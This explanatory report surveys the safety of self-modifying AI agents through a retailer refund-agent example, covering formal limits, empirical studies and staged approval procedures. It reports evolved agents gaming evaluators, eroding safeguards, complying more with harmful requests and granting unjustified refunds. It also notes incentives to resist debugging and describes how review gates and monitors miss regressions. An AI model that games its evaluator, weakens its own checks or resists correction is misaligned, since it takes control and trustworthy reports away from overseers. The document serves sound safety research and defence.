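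People can already justify beliefs about a machine's behavior without predicting its individual actions. The builders of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its moves, because otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that it was trying to win. The corresponding rule in the formal work allows a parent system to prove statements about all of its successor's actions, but not about which one it will choose. The retailer can make a statement of this kind and check it without predicting the refunds: "For every refund that the agent proposes, fixed code outside the agent sends the request to a person."

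The usual mathematical model of a rational agent is poorly suited to predicting how a system will behave after it changes itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that standard expected-utility theory assumes an agent has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. In that model, an agent that knows its future self will act rationally also knows exactly what that self will do. Fallenstein and Soares use formal proofs instead, but acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote, the available results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop once an outcome is good enough.

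These models are far from today's language-model agents, but Soares and Fallenstein make a fair case for theory. If a mistake could be catastrophic, they want an explanation of why the system should behave well in untested situations, not just good test results and an intuition that they will hold up elsewhere. The abstract models supply part of that explanation, mainly by identifying which statements about a successor might be provable.

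### Which agents would change their own goals

Predictions about a successor usually assume that it will pursue the same goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when that assumption is safe. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function, or its policy for choosing actions, at the next step. Whether the agent changes its goal depends on how it values the future.

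Suppose the retailer's agent were rational in this sense and expected 100 complaints tomorrow. Its present goal gives it one point for each complaint it resolves fairly, and it will resolve 80 if it keeps that goal. If it instead adopted a goal that awards 100 points whatever happens, it would have no reason to work and would resolve only 10.

| Type of agent | How it values tomorrow | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
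|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have tomorrow | 80 | 100 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour will stay the same | 80 | 80 | Indifferent, so it may change it |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for the change in behaviour | 80 | 10 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that hedonistic agents have an incentive to modify themselves and that realistic agents do not. The option to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees how the change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when doing so gives a strict gain. Schmidhuber's machine also fits this pattern, because it can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according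 to the old one.

The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that the theorem fails for an agent that doesn't always choose the best available action. One poor modification can make the agent worse at choosing the next, and its performance may decline exponentially.

A stable goal is not always good for the people in charge, because an agent that protects its goal will also protect a badly written one. Soares and Fallenstein expect agents much smarter than people to have, by default, incentives to resist attempts to change or debug them.

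A language-model agent doesn't calculate expected utility in this way, but the same distinction applies to its evaluator. If a nightly variant can include its own scoring script, and the job uses that script to judge the variant, the loop evaluates changes as a hedonistic agent would. The retailer can prevent this by scoring every variant with the previous script and storing that script where the job can't edit it. This still depends on the old script measuring the right thing.

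### When self-modification undermines learning

An agent can keep its goal and still lose the ability to learn reliably from evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the "utility-learning tension". A change that raises an agent's score can also make the agent so flexible that its score no longer indicates how it will handle new cases.

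A standard guarantee from learning theory applies to a learner that chooses a rule from a family of rules after seeing examples. If the family is limited enough, then with enough examples the learner will probably choose a rule almost as good as the best in the family, whatever the distribution of cases. The relevant limit is on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can sort into two groups in every possible way.

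One example is a learner that labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in any way but can't label three points positive, negative, positive. In general, degree $d$ gives a VC dimension, the largest number of points the learner can label in every possible way, of $d+1$. Suppose the learner raises the degree whenever doing so improves its score. With 20 examples, degree 19 is enough to match any set of labels, including random ones, so a perfect score on those examples would give no assurance that the learner will label a new point correctly.

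For a self-modifying agent, one has to consider every rule in every version that the agent might reach by following its own procedure for accepting changes. Wang and colleagues call this combined family $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$. The guarantee survives if and only if there is a finite number $K$ such that

$$\text{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K$$

Limiting the capacity of each version isn't enough. A version that consists of one fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can replace it with any other fixed rule may have unlimited capacity overall. Similarly, the retailer's agent might be able to reach an enormous range of programs over several years, even if each night's code is short and simple.

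Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates:

- **Validation.** The error rate on separate test data falls by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling error and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
- **Capacity.** The new version stays within a family whose rules and size people fixed before looking at the test data.

Under their assumptions, every accepted change very probably lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$, which also limits the number of accepted changes. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the family has a rate of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten accepted changes. Thirty accepted changes in a month would suggest that the gates had failed or that the assumptions no longer held.

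The guarantee holds only if the gates stay in place. An agent that pursues a higher score may have an incentive to weaken them. If another gate protects the first, that gate needs protection too. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully solve this regress. For a system as limited as the retailer's, keeping the gates outside the agent's control would stop the regress.

Other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The theorem requires examples from a fixed distribution, but customers complain about different things in December and July. It also requires a reliable upper limit on capacity, and nobody has a standard way to calculate one for a combination of prompts, tools and code, which Wang and colleagues describe as an open practical problem. Learning may still succeed without the guarantee. Large neural networks often handle new cases much better than worst-case theory would predict, so an agent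 that exceeds the limit may perform well, but its operator can't use this theorem to show that it will.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety. Human corrections are also a finite set of examples, and an agent may no longer generalise from them after unrestricted self-modification. Suppose staff mark 50 refund refusals as unfair. An agent with limited capacity may have to learn a general rule to fit those examples, while a more flexible one could make exceptions for those 50 customers and change nothing else. Staff would see all 50 cases corrected either way.

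### What no general checker can decide

Computability theory sets a different kind of limit, which applies to any automatic checker, whether or not it is part of the agent. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

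Suppose a checker could examine any agent and determine whether it would ever pay a refund above the permitted limit. For any program $P$, we could write an agent that runs $P$ and then, if $P$ finishes, pays an oversized refund. We could then use the checker to determine whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every $P$, so the checker can't exist.

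*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It assumes that a superintelligence contains a program that includes every program a universal computer could run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating all of this, which the paper describes as impossible in both theory and practice.

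Their title overstates the result. Although no method works for every possible program, people may still be able to verify a particular program or contain a particular machine. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) goes further, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether people can decide if a machine has a trait such as being contained. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. In principle, someone could check a finite list of cases one by one, although the list might be far too long.

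The undecidability theorem applies just as much to ordinary software, because a fixed program can treat instructions as data and rewrite them as it runs, so it can do anything a self-rewriting program can do. Engineers can still prove useful facts about ordinary software, partly because they write critical code in a form that is easy to check. But a self-evolving agent selects code that scores well, and unless its evaluator also rewards simplicity, the code may get harder to check with every rewrite.

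### Rejecting whatever can't be verified

A checker can review changes without being able to decide every case. For example, it can search for a proof that a change is safe and reject the change if it hasn't found one after an hour. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, so the broadest claims that undecidability makes review impossible are wrong. But a checker that always gives an answer and never passes an unsafe program must reject some safe ones, because otherwise it would decide every case correctly, which the theorem shows is impossible.

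A checker that accepts only changes proven safe will also reject some safe ones, and how many depends on what the agent submits. Suppose a retailer requires proof that no refund will exceed the price of the order. If the refund routine uses only simple arithmetic on a few known inputs, the checker can probably verify a new version of it. It may be unable to verify a more accurate version that calls a language model to interpret the complaint, even if that version would never overpay anyone. New prompts are even harder to verify, because there is no practical way to prove how a large model will respond to every message a customer might send.

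Fixed code between the agent and the payment system can let the reviewer allow some of these changes. If that code refuses any payment above the order price, no prompt edit can cause an overpayment, so the reviewer doesn't have to block prompt edits for that reason. But this works only for limits that a program can check. Nobody has a formal definition of a summary that misleads the person who approves refunds, so under a strict rule the retailer would have to freeze everything that affects those summaries, which would also block many harmless improvements.

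A reviewer can also accept many more changes by requiring proof only that the agent will stay within certain limits, and leaving usefulness to tests. A Gödel machine requires proof that a change is useful. By that standard, a reviewer would have to refuse the Darwin Gödel Machine's practice of having a model choose among several attempts, because the benefit depends on the model's judgement.

Whether strict rejection is worth the cost depends on how much the bad changes would lose, as some invented figures show. Over a month, the retailer's agent proposes 30 changes. Twenty are safe and would save £500 each, two would lose £50,000 each, and eight would make no difference. If the checker can verify only eight of the 20 useful changes, the retailer forgoes £6,000 in savings but avoids £100,000 in losses. If the two bad changes would lose only £1,000 each, the retailer forgoes the same £6,000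 to avoid £2,000 in losses.

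## Testing whether safe behaviour survives self-modification

The retailer has to test whatever it can't prove about its agent, such as whether the approver's summaries are accurate. One test before release isn't enough, because the agent may have a new version every morning.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each accepted change carries a 1% chance of an unnoticed safety regression, meaning a loss of safe behaviour that the previous version had. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one regression in $n$ changes is

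$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each change independently has a 1% chance of introducing a safety regression, the chance of at least one regression is 26% after 30 changes, 63% after 100 and 97% after a year of nightly changes. A later change may remove a regression, so the system could still be safe after 100 changes.

Real changes are rarely independent. If one fault in the nightly job causes all the regressions, they will tend to arrive together. In the extreme case, either all 100 changes are bad or none are, and the chance of at least one regression is only 1%. At the other extreme, every run of 100 changes contains exactly one regression, and the chance is 100%. The 63% is therefore less useful as a forecast than as a warning that small risks can add up.

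The calculation also leaves out changes that are harmless alone but unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one update that adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another that adds a bank account the group can use. Bob can use the account only if both updates are made. The researchers tested pairs of updates from existing self-evolution methods in one agent, counting only pairs in which each update was safe by itself. On one benchmark 22 of 157 pairs were unsafe, and on another 19 of 1,243. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe.

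A hundred retained changes form 4,950 pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe pair would be over 99%.

Testing after every change reduces the risk. If a new safety test catches 80% of the regressions that would otherwise go unnoticed, the risk per change falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the risk over 100 changes falls from 63% to 18%. Running the same test twice won't reduce the risk per change by another 80%, because the second run will mostly miss the same regressions as the first.

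### Why selection on a score favours unsafe changes

Self-modification can weaken safe behaviour by accident, but an evaluator can also favour variants that are less safe. Safeguards often take time or block a task, so an evaluator that measures only how quickly a system closes complaints will favour variants that skip safeguards and discard variants that add a slow but useful check. In one run, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score without doing what the metric was meant to measure.

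Liu and Long (2026) measured this effect in *Masked Erosion* with an agent whose notes contained login details for several people. Four written safeguards discouraged the agent from using the wrong person's login. For example, one labelled each note with its owner, and another told the agent to check a login against the user's own. In most of the 411 improvement loops, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard per round and recorded whether the acceptance rule allowed the deletion.

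Because the safeguards overlapped, deleting one usually caused no visible harm. Under a rule that accepted any variant with a higher score on 40 tasks, five of six loops lost adequate protection. Most of these deletions barely affected the agent's success, so they were accepted largely by chance. When the rule required a statistically significant improvement, none of six loops lost adequate protection.

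The stricter rule worked less well where safeguards made tasks harder to complete. In a simulated operations service, following all four safeguards used so many of the agent's steps that it often couldn't finish, and 7 of 12 loops lost protection even under the stricter rule. More precise scoring made the problem worse. When one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, all the loops that scored variants on 20 tasks kept their protection, while all those that used 40 tasks lost it. The larger sample made it easier to detect the gain from removing the safeguard.

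These loops show which changes an acceptance rule allows, but not how often an agent would propose such deletions. When So and colleagues let a model rewrite the text freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often weakened the checks inside one.

### What happens to safety as agents evolve

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that handles a task) in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and saving strategies. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a system built on Qwen2.5-72B, and scored the results only on coding exercises. The researchers gave both systems harmful coding requests before and after these changes, then repeated the test with a short warning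 in the prompt, such as an instruction to treat memories as references only.

| System and measure | Before | After evolution | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: fulfilled harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: fulfilled harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

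The new workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model pick the best, much like one of the changes the Darwin Gödel Machine adopted. It looked safe, but the model sometimes chose a more detailed answer, which could be more dangerous when the request was harmful.

Safety declined at different speeds. All the tested models that trained themselves on coding tasks they had invented became less safe, and tests of two of them every ten steps showed a gradual decline. When agents learned from memory, the decline could be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Each check used only ten test queries, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. Still, a retailer that tested its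 agent once a month might notice a gradual decline in time but pay out weeks of unjustified refunds after a sudden one.

In the tool test, the researchers had eight models write a tool during a harmless task and then gave them a similar task in which security mattered. On average, 65.5% of cases were unsafe. The test had no before-and-after comparison, so this figure measures how insecurely the agents made and used tools, not whether they got worse.

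An agent can also become less safe without any bad experiences. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was only 38%, so longer prompts don't explain the increase. They attribute it to the memories recording how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding memories of refusals helped, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests.

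Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, seem to have found the opposite about harmless experience. They tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. After learning from a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks, agents in 15 of the combinations caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless tasks. When all the earlier tasks were harmless too, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

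The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues tested their evolved agents with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested theirs with harmless ones. Harmless experience may make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request but not more likely to do harm unasked. The retailer needs both kinds of test, since some customers will ask for refunds they aren't entitled to.

A test of self-modification also needs an unchanged agent for comparison, because agents that never evolve fail too. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each evolving agent with one that stayed the same. In 720 tests, the evolved agents failed 316 times and the unchanged ones never did. But the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agents passed, so the lack of failures is little evidence of how safe those agents were. Across every candidate test from the search, evolved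 agents failed in 32% of 3,435 attempts and unchanged agents in 24%. This is a better estimate of the difference, although these tests also came from a search for failures. In the 720 selected tests, the evolved agents also completed more tasks, 47% against 36%, so someone tracking only performance would have seen an improvement.

Self-modification can make an agent safer when the evaluator rewards safety. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises an agent's prompt, safety rules, memory and tool permissions, and keeps revisions based on both safety and usefulness. The success rate of attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5% on the benchmark that guided the revisions. On a separate benchmark, a score for harmful behaviour fell from 19.8% to 9.8%.

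### Why failures persist and how agents recover

Detecting a failure doesn't guarantee that a system will stop running the failed version. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that check permission before acting. Each program was correct at first, and language models then edited it repeatedly, mostly to make it more efficient. A typical edit saved the result of a permission check and reused it until the user's access token changed.

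For four rounds, the system used a new version only if it passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on something outside the program's own records, such as whether somebody had withdrawn an approval. The saved result could now be out of date even though the token hadn't changed. Of the 24 lineages that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were now running unsafe programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to miss permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct.

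All the original programs still worked under the new rules because they checked permission on every request. This showed that the new rules had not made the task impossible and that the edits had caused the failures.

Old test scores can keep a failed program in use. In another 48 lines, the researchers used selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, OpenEvolve, both of which rank stored programs by past results. In 22 of these lines, the system kept choosing an unsafe program even though each archive contained a correct one.

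| Result after 60 rounds, out of 48 lines | Old scores kept | Scores updated |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Unsafe on new combinations of events | 25 | 3 |

The system has to retest the version it is about to run. When the researchers retested only the version the editor would revise next, all 22 unsafe programs from the first experiment stayed in service. When they retested the version due to run, no unsafe programs stayed in service on the original tests, and two did on the new combinations.

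A failed program can also stay in use because some systems keep the current version whenever every proposed replacement fails, even if the current version has failed too. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair the same 42 failed programs. Every proposal failed in six cases for GPT and eight for Claude. Keeping the current program left all 14 cases unsafe, while falling back to the original program made them all safe.

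Repairs also worked better when models started from the original program instead of the failed version. Three other models spent six rounds trying to repair the 42 programs. When they edited the failed version, 14 lines were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the original. The remaining gap varied by model and was largest for Qwen3 Coder. A model that edits the failed version may build on the mistaken assumption that caused the failure.

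Stricter testing did not remove the benefits of self-modification. In a larger experiment, lines that had to pass the full set of tests every round ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run on average, excluding testing costs. However, all these experiments began with a correct program and used tests with clear answers. The retailer could write similar tests for its refund limit, but testing the approver's summaries would take more judgement.

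### Testing a line of versions

The retailer's safety tests should be separate from the evaluator that picks each night's winner, and the agent shouldn't be able to read or edit them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, likewise keeps the safety requirements and the evaluator out of reach of the improvement procedure. It finds little evidence so far about safety when that procedure changes between generations.

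The nightly job can still reject variants that fail a safety test. But test cases used to select variants can give inflated results, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the retailer also needs a set that it never uses for selection. Qu and colleagues used their separate benchmark as such a set.

The retailer should also confirm that its tests can fail. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes writing safety checks before building each new feature, then running every check on deliberately broken versions to confirm that it can fail. The retailer could run its tests on a variant built to hide earlier refund claims. Soni's system passed the original action-safety checks, unchanged, in six further releases. This is weak evidence about self-evolving agents, though, because Soni tested his own system, checked its main safety rule exhaustively only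 in a simplified model, and developed the releases himself instead of having the system do it.

The tests should run after every accepted change, before the new version starts serving customers. They should also run when the refund policy changes or the developer updates the model, even if the agent hasn't rewritten anything that night.

Testers need to compare each version with the first one as well as the previous one. Suppose the retailer accepts any faster variant whose compliance with the refund policy is at most one percentage point below the current version's. Thirty accepted changes could lower compliance from 98% to 68%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Applying the same one-point limit to the first version's compliance would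 stop the decline at 97%, apart from sampling error.

The risk from sampling error grows with the number of tests. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable variants, and the agent proposes an unacceptable one every night for 30 nights, there is a 79% chance that at least one passes. In simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that ignored this accumulation. Policies that limited errors across the whole series controlled bio-creep and still approved most useful changes.

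Those policies assume that the cases come from the same distribution throughout, a limitation that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) tries to overcome. The retailer can reduce the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the first version and testing it on the same recent complaints as the new one, so that the December rush affects both results. The retailer also needs some absolute limits, because a change in the law could make even the first version unsafe.

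After many accepted changes, perhaps once a month, the retailer should run a broader set of tests for harmful combinations and lost safeguards. Ordinary safety tests can miss lost safeguards. In one loop that So and colleagues ran, the acceptance rule rejected any variant that caused new harm in the tests, but it accepted three deletions of safeguards in a row. The final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with its usual model and in 57.5% with a weaker model, which relied on different safeguards. A retailer could discover the loss in the same way if it switched to a cheaper model.

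To find lost safeguards earlier, So and colleagues tested each variant by removing each of its remaining safeguards in turn, and accepted it only if it stayed safe every time. None of the six loops lost protection under this rule, and the agents were no less successful at their tasks. In the operations service, where safeguards used a lot of resources, every loop again kept its protection, but the agents' success rate fell by 35 percentage points.

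## Approving, recording and reversing each change

Test results protect customers only if the retailer uses them to decide which version of the agent runs. The retailer therefore needs a procedure for taking each change from proposal to installation, and for removing it if it goes wrong.

Autonomic computing, a programme for self-managing software that IBM launched in 2001, is a precedent. Such software repeatedly monitors a system, analyses whether a change is needed, plans the change and executes it. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K, after the four steps and the store of knowledge they share. People supply the goals in advance. Tan classifies these systems as self-tuning at most, because they adjust settings but don't write new code. Engineers can check a range of settings before release, so a plan can go straight to execution. When an agent writes its own code, nobody has seen the options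 beforehand, so the checks have to come between planning and execution.

### From proposal to retention

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a recommendation to promote changes in stages: replay of old cases, a sandbox, release to a few users, independent review and then wider release, with criteria for rollback. A version for the retailer might look like this:

| Step | What happens | What the agent must not control | How a failure shows |
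|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent submits an edit and its reason | The log of proposals | The running code contains an edit that isn't in the log |
| Isolated trial | A copy handles old complaints with no access to real accounts | The copy's permissions and network access | The copy reaches a live system |
| Fixed requirements | Staff's safety tests run on the copy | The tests, pass marks and results | A deliberately broken version passes |
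| Approval | A person or a separate program accepts or refuses | The permission to install | Reviewers accept planted faults |
| Limited release | The new version serves perhaps 5% of customers | The program that assigns customers to versions | The new version gets unusually easy complaints |
| Monitoring | Staff compare both versions on the same day's complaints | Logs, alarms and the stop switch | Logs have gaps, or customers reopen more complaints |
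| Retention or reversal | The retailer extends the release or restores the old version | Stored versions and the code that restores them | The restored version behaves differently from before |

The permission to install matters most, because an agent that can write directly to the live system can skip every other step.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the middle of such a procedure with agents that wrote rules for themselves after failures. Where possible, a program outside the agent's reach replayed old sessions with the new rule in force. It kept the rule only if the score on the original failure rose by at least 0.05, on a 0-to-1 scale, and no replayed case's score fell by 0.05 or more. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the program rejected 1,062, basing 383 of those rejections on replay. Of those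 383 rules, 211 had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work, so a check of the original failure alone would have accepted them.

The gate replayed at most two working cases per round, so it probably missed other damage. On one benchmark it couldn't replay sessions and could only check whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions. It rejected no changes on that benchmark, which should worry anyone who relies on such a gate.

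Rules that passed individually could also cause harm in combination. With one model, the agent began 0.017 ahead of an unmodified agent and ended 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Another check replayed stored cases with all the rules in force, but it tested for a drop of 0.05 in a single case and could not detect a small decline spread over many tasks. The retailer's comparison with its frozen first version could reveal that kind of decline. Tayebati and colleagues did not test agents whose rules took effect without a gate, so their results don't show how much the gate helped. They also assumed the agent would not try to evade the gate.

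Limited release complicates permissions because two versions run at once. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units. If two successors each inherit its permissions, they can spend 200 between them while each stays within its limit. In the paper's design, a ledger outside the agents divides the unspent budget between the successors and shuts off the old version in the same step. The design also refuses approvals from certifiers that the candidate controls. Otherwise, the retailer's agent could create three reviewing agents and have each approve its change. These protections cover only actions that pass through the ledger's checkpoint, so they would miss a payment route that the retailer forgot to register.

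### Verification, a fallback and a certificate

Tan requires any system that rewrites its own code to have verification, a fallback, and a certificate as evidence of both. To be verified, each change must pass tests, replays of past work, and checks of the rules that the system may never break, and it must withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail. The fallback is a version without AI that people have already verified and keep ready. The certificate contains the code change, the record of passed checks, the evidence of what triggered the change, and the retained fallback. An ordinary code reviewer should be able to check the certificate. One night's certificate for the retailer might contain twelve changed lines in the refund routine, the test results, a note that the schedule started the job, and the location of the fallback.

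Tan argues that the combined system can't perform worse than its fallback. This holds only if the switch is quick and reversible, and if the failed version hasn't corrupted data that the fallback uses.

The idea comes from Simplex, a design for factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to upgrade. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote, a common protection, doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new code makes the system fail. Simplex instead pairs the new component with a different one that also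 meets the essential requirements.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

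The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the backup can handle. A backup can be as simple as a predefined roll and pull, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes for avoiding collisions with the ground.

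For the retailer, the fallback could be a web form that sends each complaint to a member of staff. Restoring the previous day's version of the agent would cause less disruption, but nobody has verified that version to the same standard as the form. Staff must also still be able to handle the volume of complaints. If they can handle 200 a day and the agent now handles 5,000, switching to the form would leave most customers without an answer.

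Simplex also needs a monitor that can recognise trouble in time, so the fallback protects the retailer better against overpayments than against misleading summaries.

### What ARYA specifies and what it demonstrates

*ARYA* describes a more automated procedure. ARYA Labs, the company behind the architecture, defines six autonomy levels. At A3 the system acts after a person approves, and at A5 it acts alone within constraints. At A6 it may change its own architecture, algorithms and parameters, and the human role is "auditor". Each self-modification must pass five stages:

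1. A program inspects the code and protects modules that the system may not edit.
2. Z3, an automated theorem prover, verifies stated safety properties.
3. A "Safety Kernel", which runs as a separate service, issues a signed authorisation.
4. The change runs in a sandbox.
5. A full set of regression tests runs.

A limited release follows, with automatic rollback if performance degrades. The specification covers most of the retailer's steps and puts the authority to approve changes outside the part of the system that changes. None of the five stages includes a human reviewer, although ARYA Labs also writes that safety-critical operations need an operator's approval even at A6. The proofs can cover only properties that somebody has stated formally.

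The evidence is much weaker. The kernel blocked all 40 attempts to bypass it. Even if those attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 7%, and real attackers would look for the weakest point. The median proof took about two milliseconds, which shows that the check is fast but not that it covers the right properties. ARYA Labs reports no trial of A6 self-modification itself, so there is no data on how many changes the system proposed, how many each stage rejected, or whether the accepted ones stayed safe. The system also solved none of the SWE-bench software tasks, so there is little reason to think it can yet redesign complex code.

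### When the checker has to change

ARYA's self-improvement engine is also allowed to modify its own safety validation, but only with a proof that the safety properties still hold. Any system that can change its own design faces a version of this problem.

Suppose the retailer's tests send a complaint to the refund routine and check the amount it proposes. One night the agent moves refunds to a new component and leaves the old routine in place, unused. Every test still passes, but none runs the code that now proposes refunds. If the agent also writes the new tests, it is partly approving its own work.

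Tests of the system's inputs and outputs last longer. A test that sends in a customer's message and inspects the resulting payment request works however the agent is organised inside. Tests of internal safeguards will still need rewriting. For a redesign, Tan wants the certificate to include the new verification procedure and an argument that it preserves the rules the system may never break.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system in which agents and evaluators change together. It searches for better coders and writers, and at the same time for better reviewers to judge them. It controls each change of evaluator in four steps:

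1. The search runs in periods. Within each period, one frozen evaluator grades every agent that depends on it.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops challengers and scores them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with human or otherwise objective labels.
3. At the end of the period, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

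The scores in step 3 are estimates. If each is within $\eta$ of an evaluator's true score $Q$ on the anchor, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

If each estimate can be wrong by two percentage points, a new evaluator might be up to four points worse than the old one. Step 4 gives the new evaluator some influence. When the researchers kept the old scores, the ranking of agents barely changed.

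On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the search with a changing code reviewer produced an agent that solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. Here the agents also had to pass executable tests, so their evaluation did not depend only on the reviewer.

Reviewing scientific papers was harder. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an earlier, since-replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates. It agreed with the human decisions in the anchor 80% of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer. But no human reviewers read the AI-written papers, so nobody knows how many deserved rejection, or whether they were good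 enough to be accepted as often as the human-written ones.

This system changes its evaluators but still uses people's labels to choose between them. The retailer could do the same by having staff judge 200 old complaints and hiding their answers from the agent. A new evaluator would replace the old one only if it agreed with staff more often. If the agent later began to offer store credit, none of the 200 cases would cover it, so staff would have to judge new cases that did.

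### Forty proposals a night

Human judgement is the scarcest resource in the procedure. Suppose the nightly job produces 40 proposals and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read each one properly:

$$40 \times 30 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}200 \text{ minutes} = 20 \text{ hours}$$

That is 140 hours a week, or full-time work for three or four people. Automatic tests can reject some proposals before anyone reads them. If they rejected 46%, as the gate of Tayebati and colleagues did, about 22 proposals a day would remain, which would take 11 hours to read. To cut the reading further, the retailer could sample the proposals, sort them by risk or have another model review them.

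A reviewer who reads four of the 40 changes at random needs two hours. If one of the 40 is bad, the reviewer has only a 10% chance of catching it. Sampling is better at revealing a persistent fault in the nightly job. If four of the 40 are bad every night, the reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing at least one on the first night and a 95% chance over a week. By the end of that week, though, the agent would have installed about 25 bad changes.

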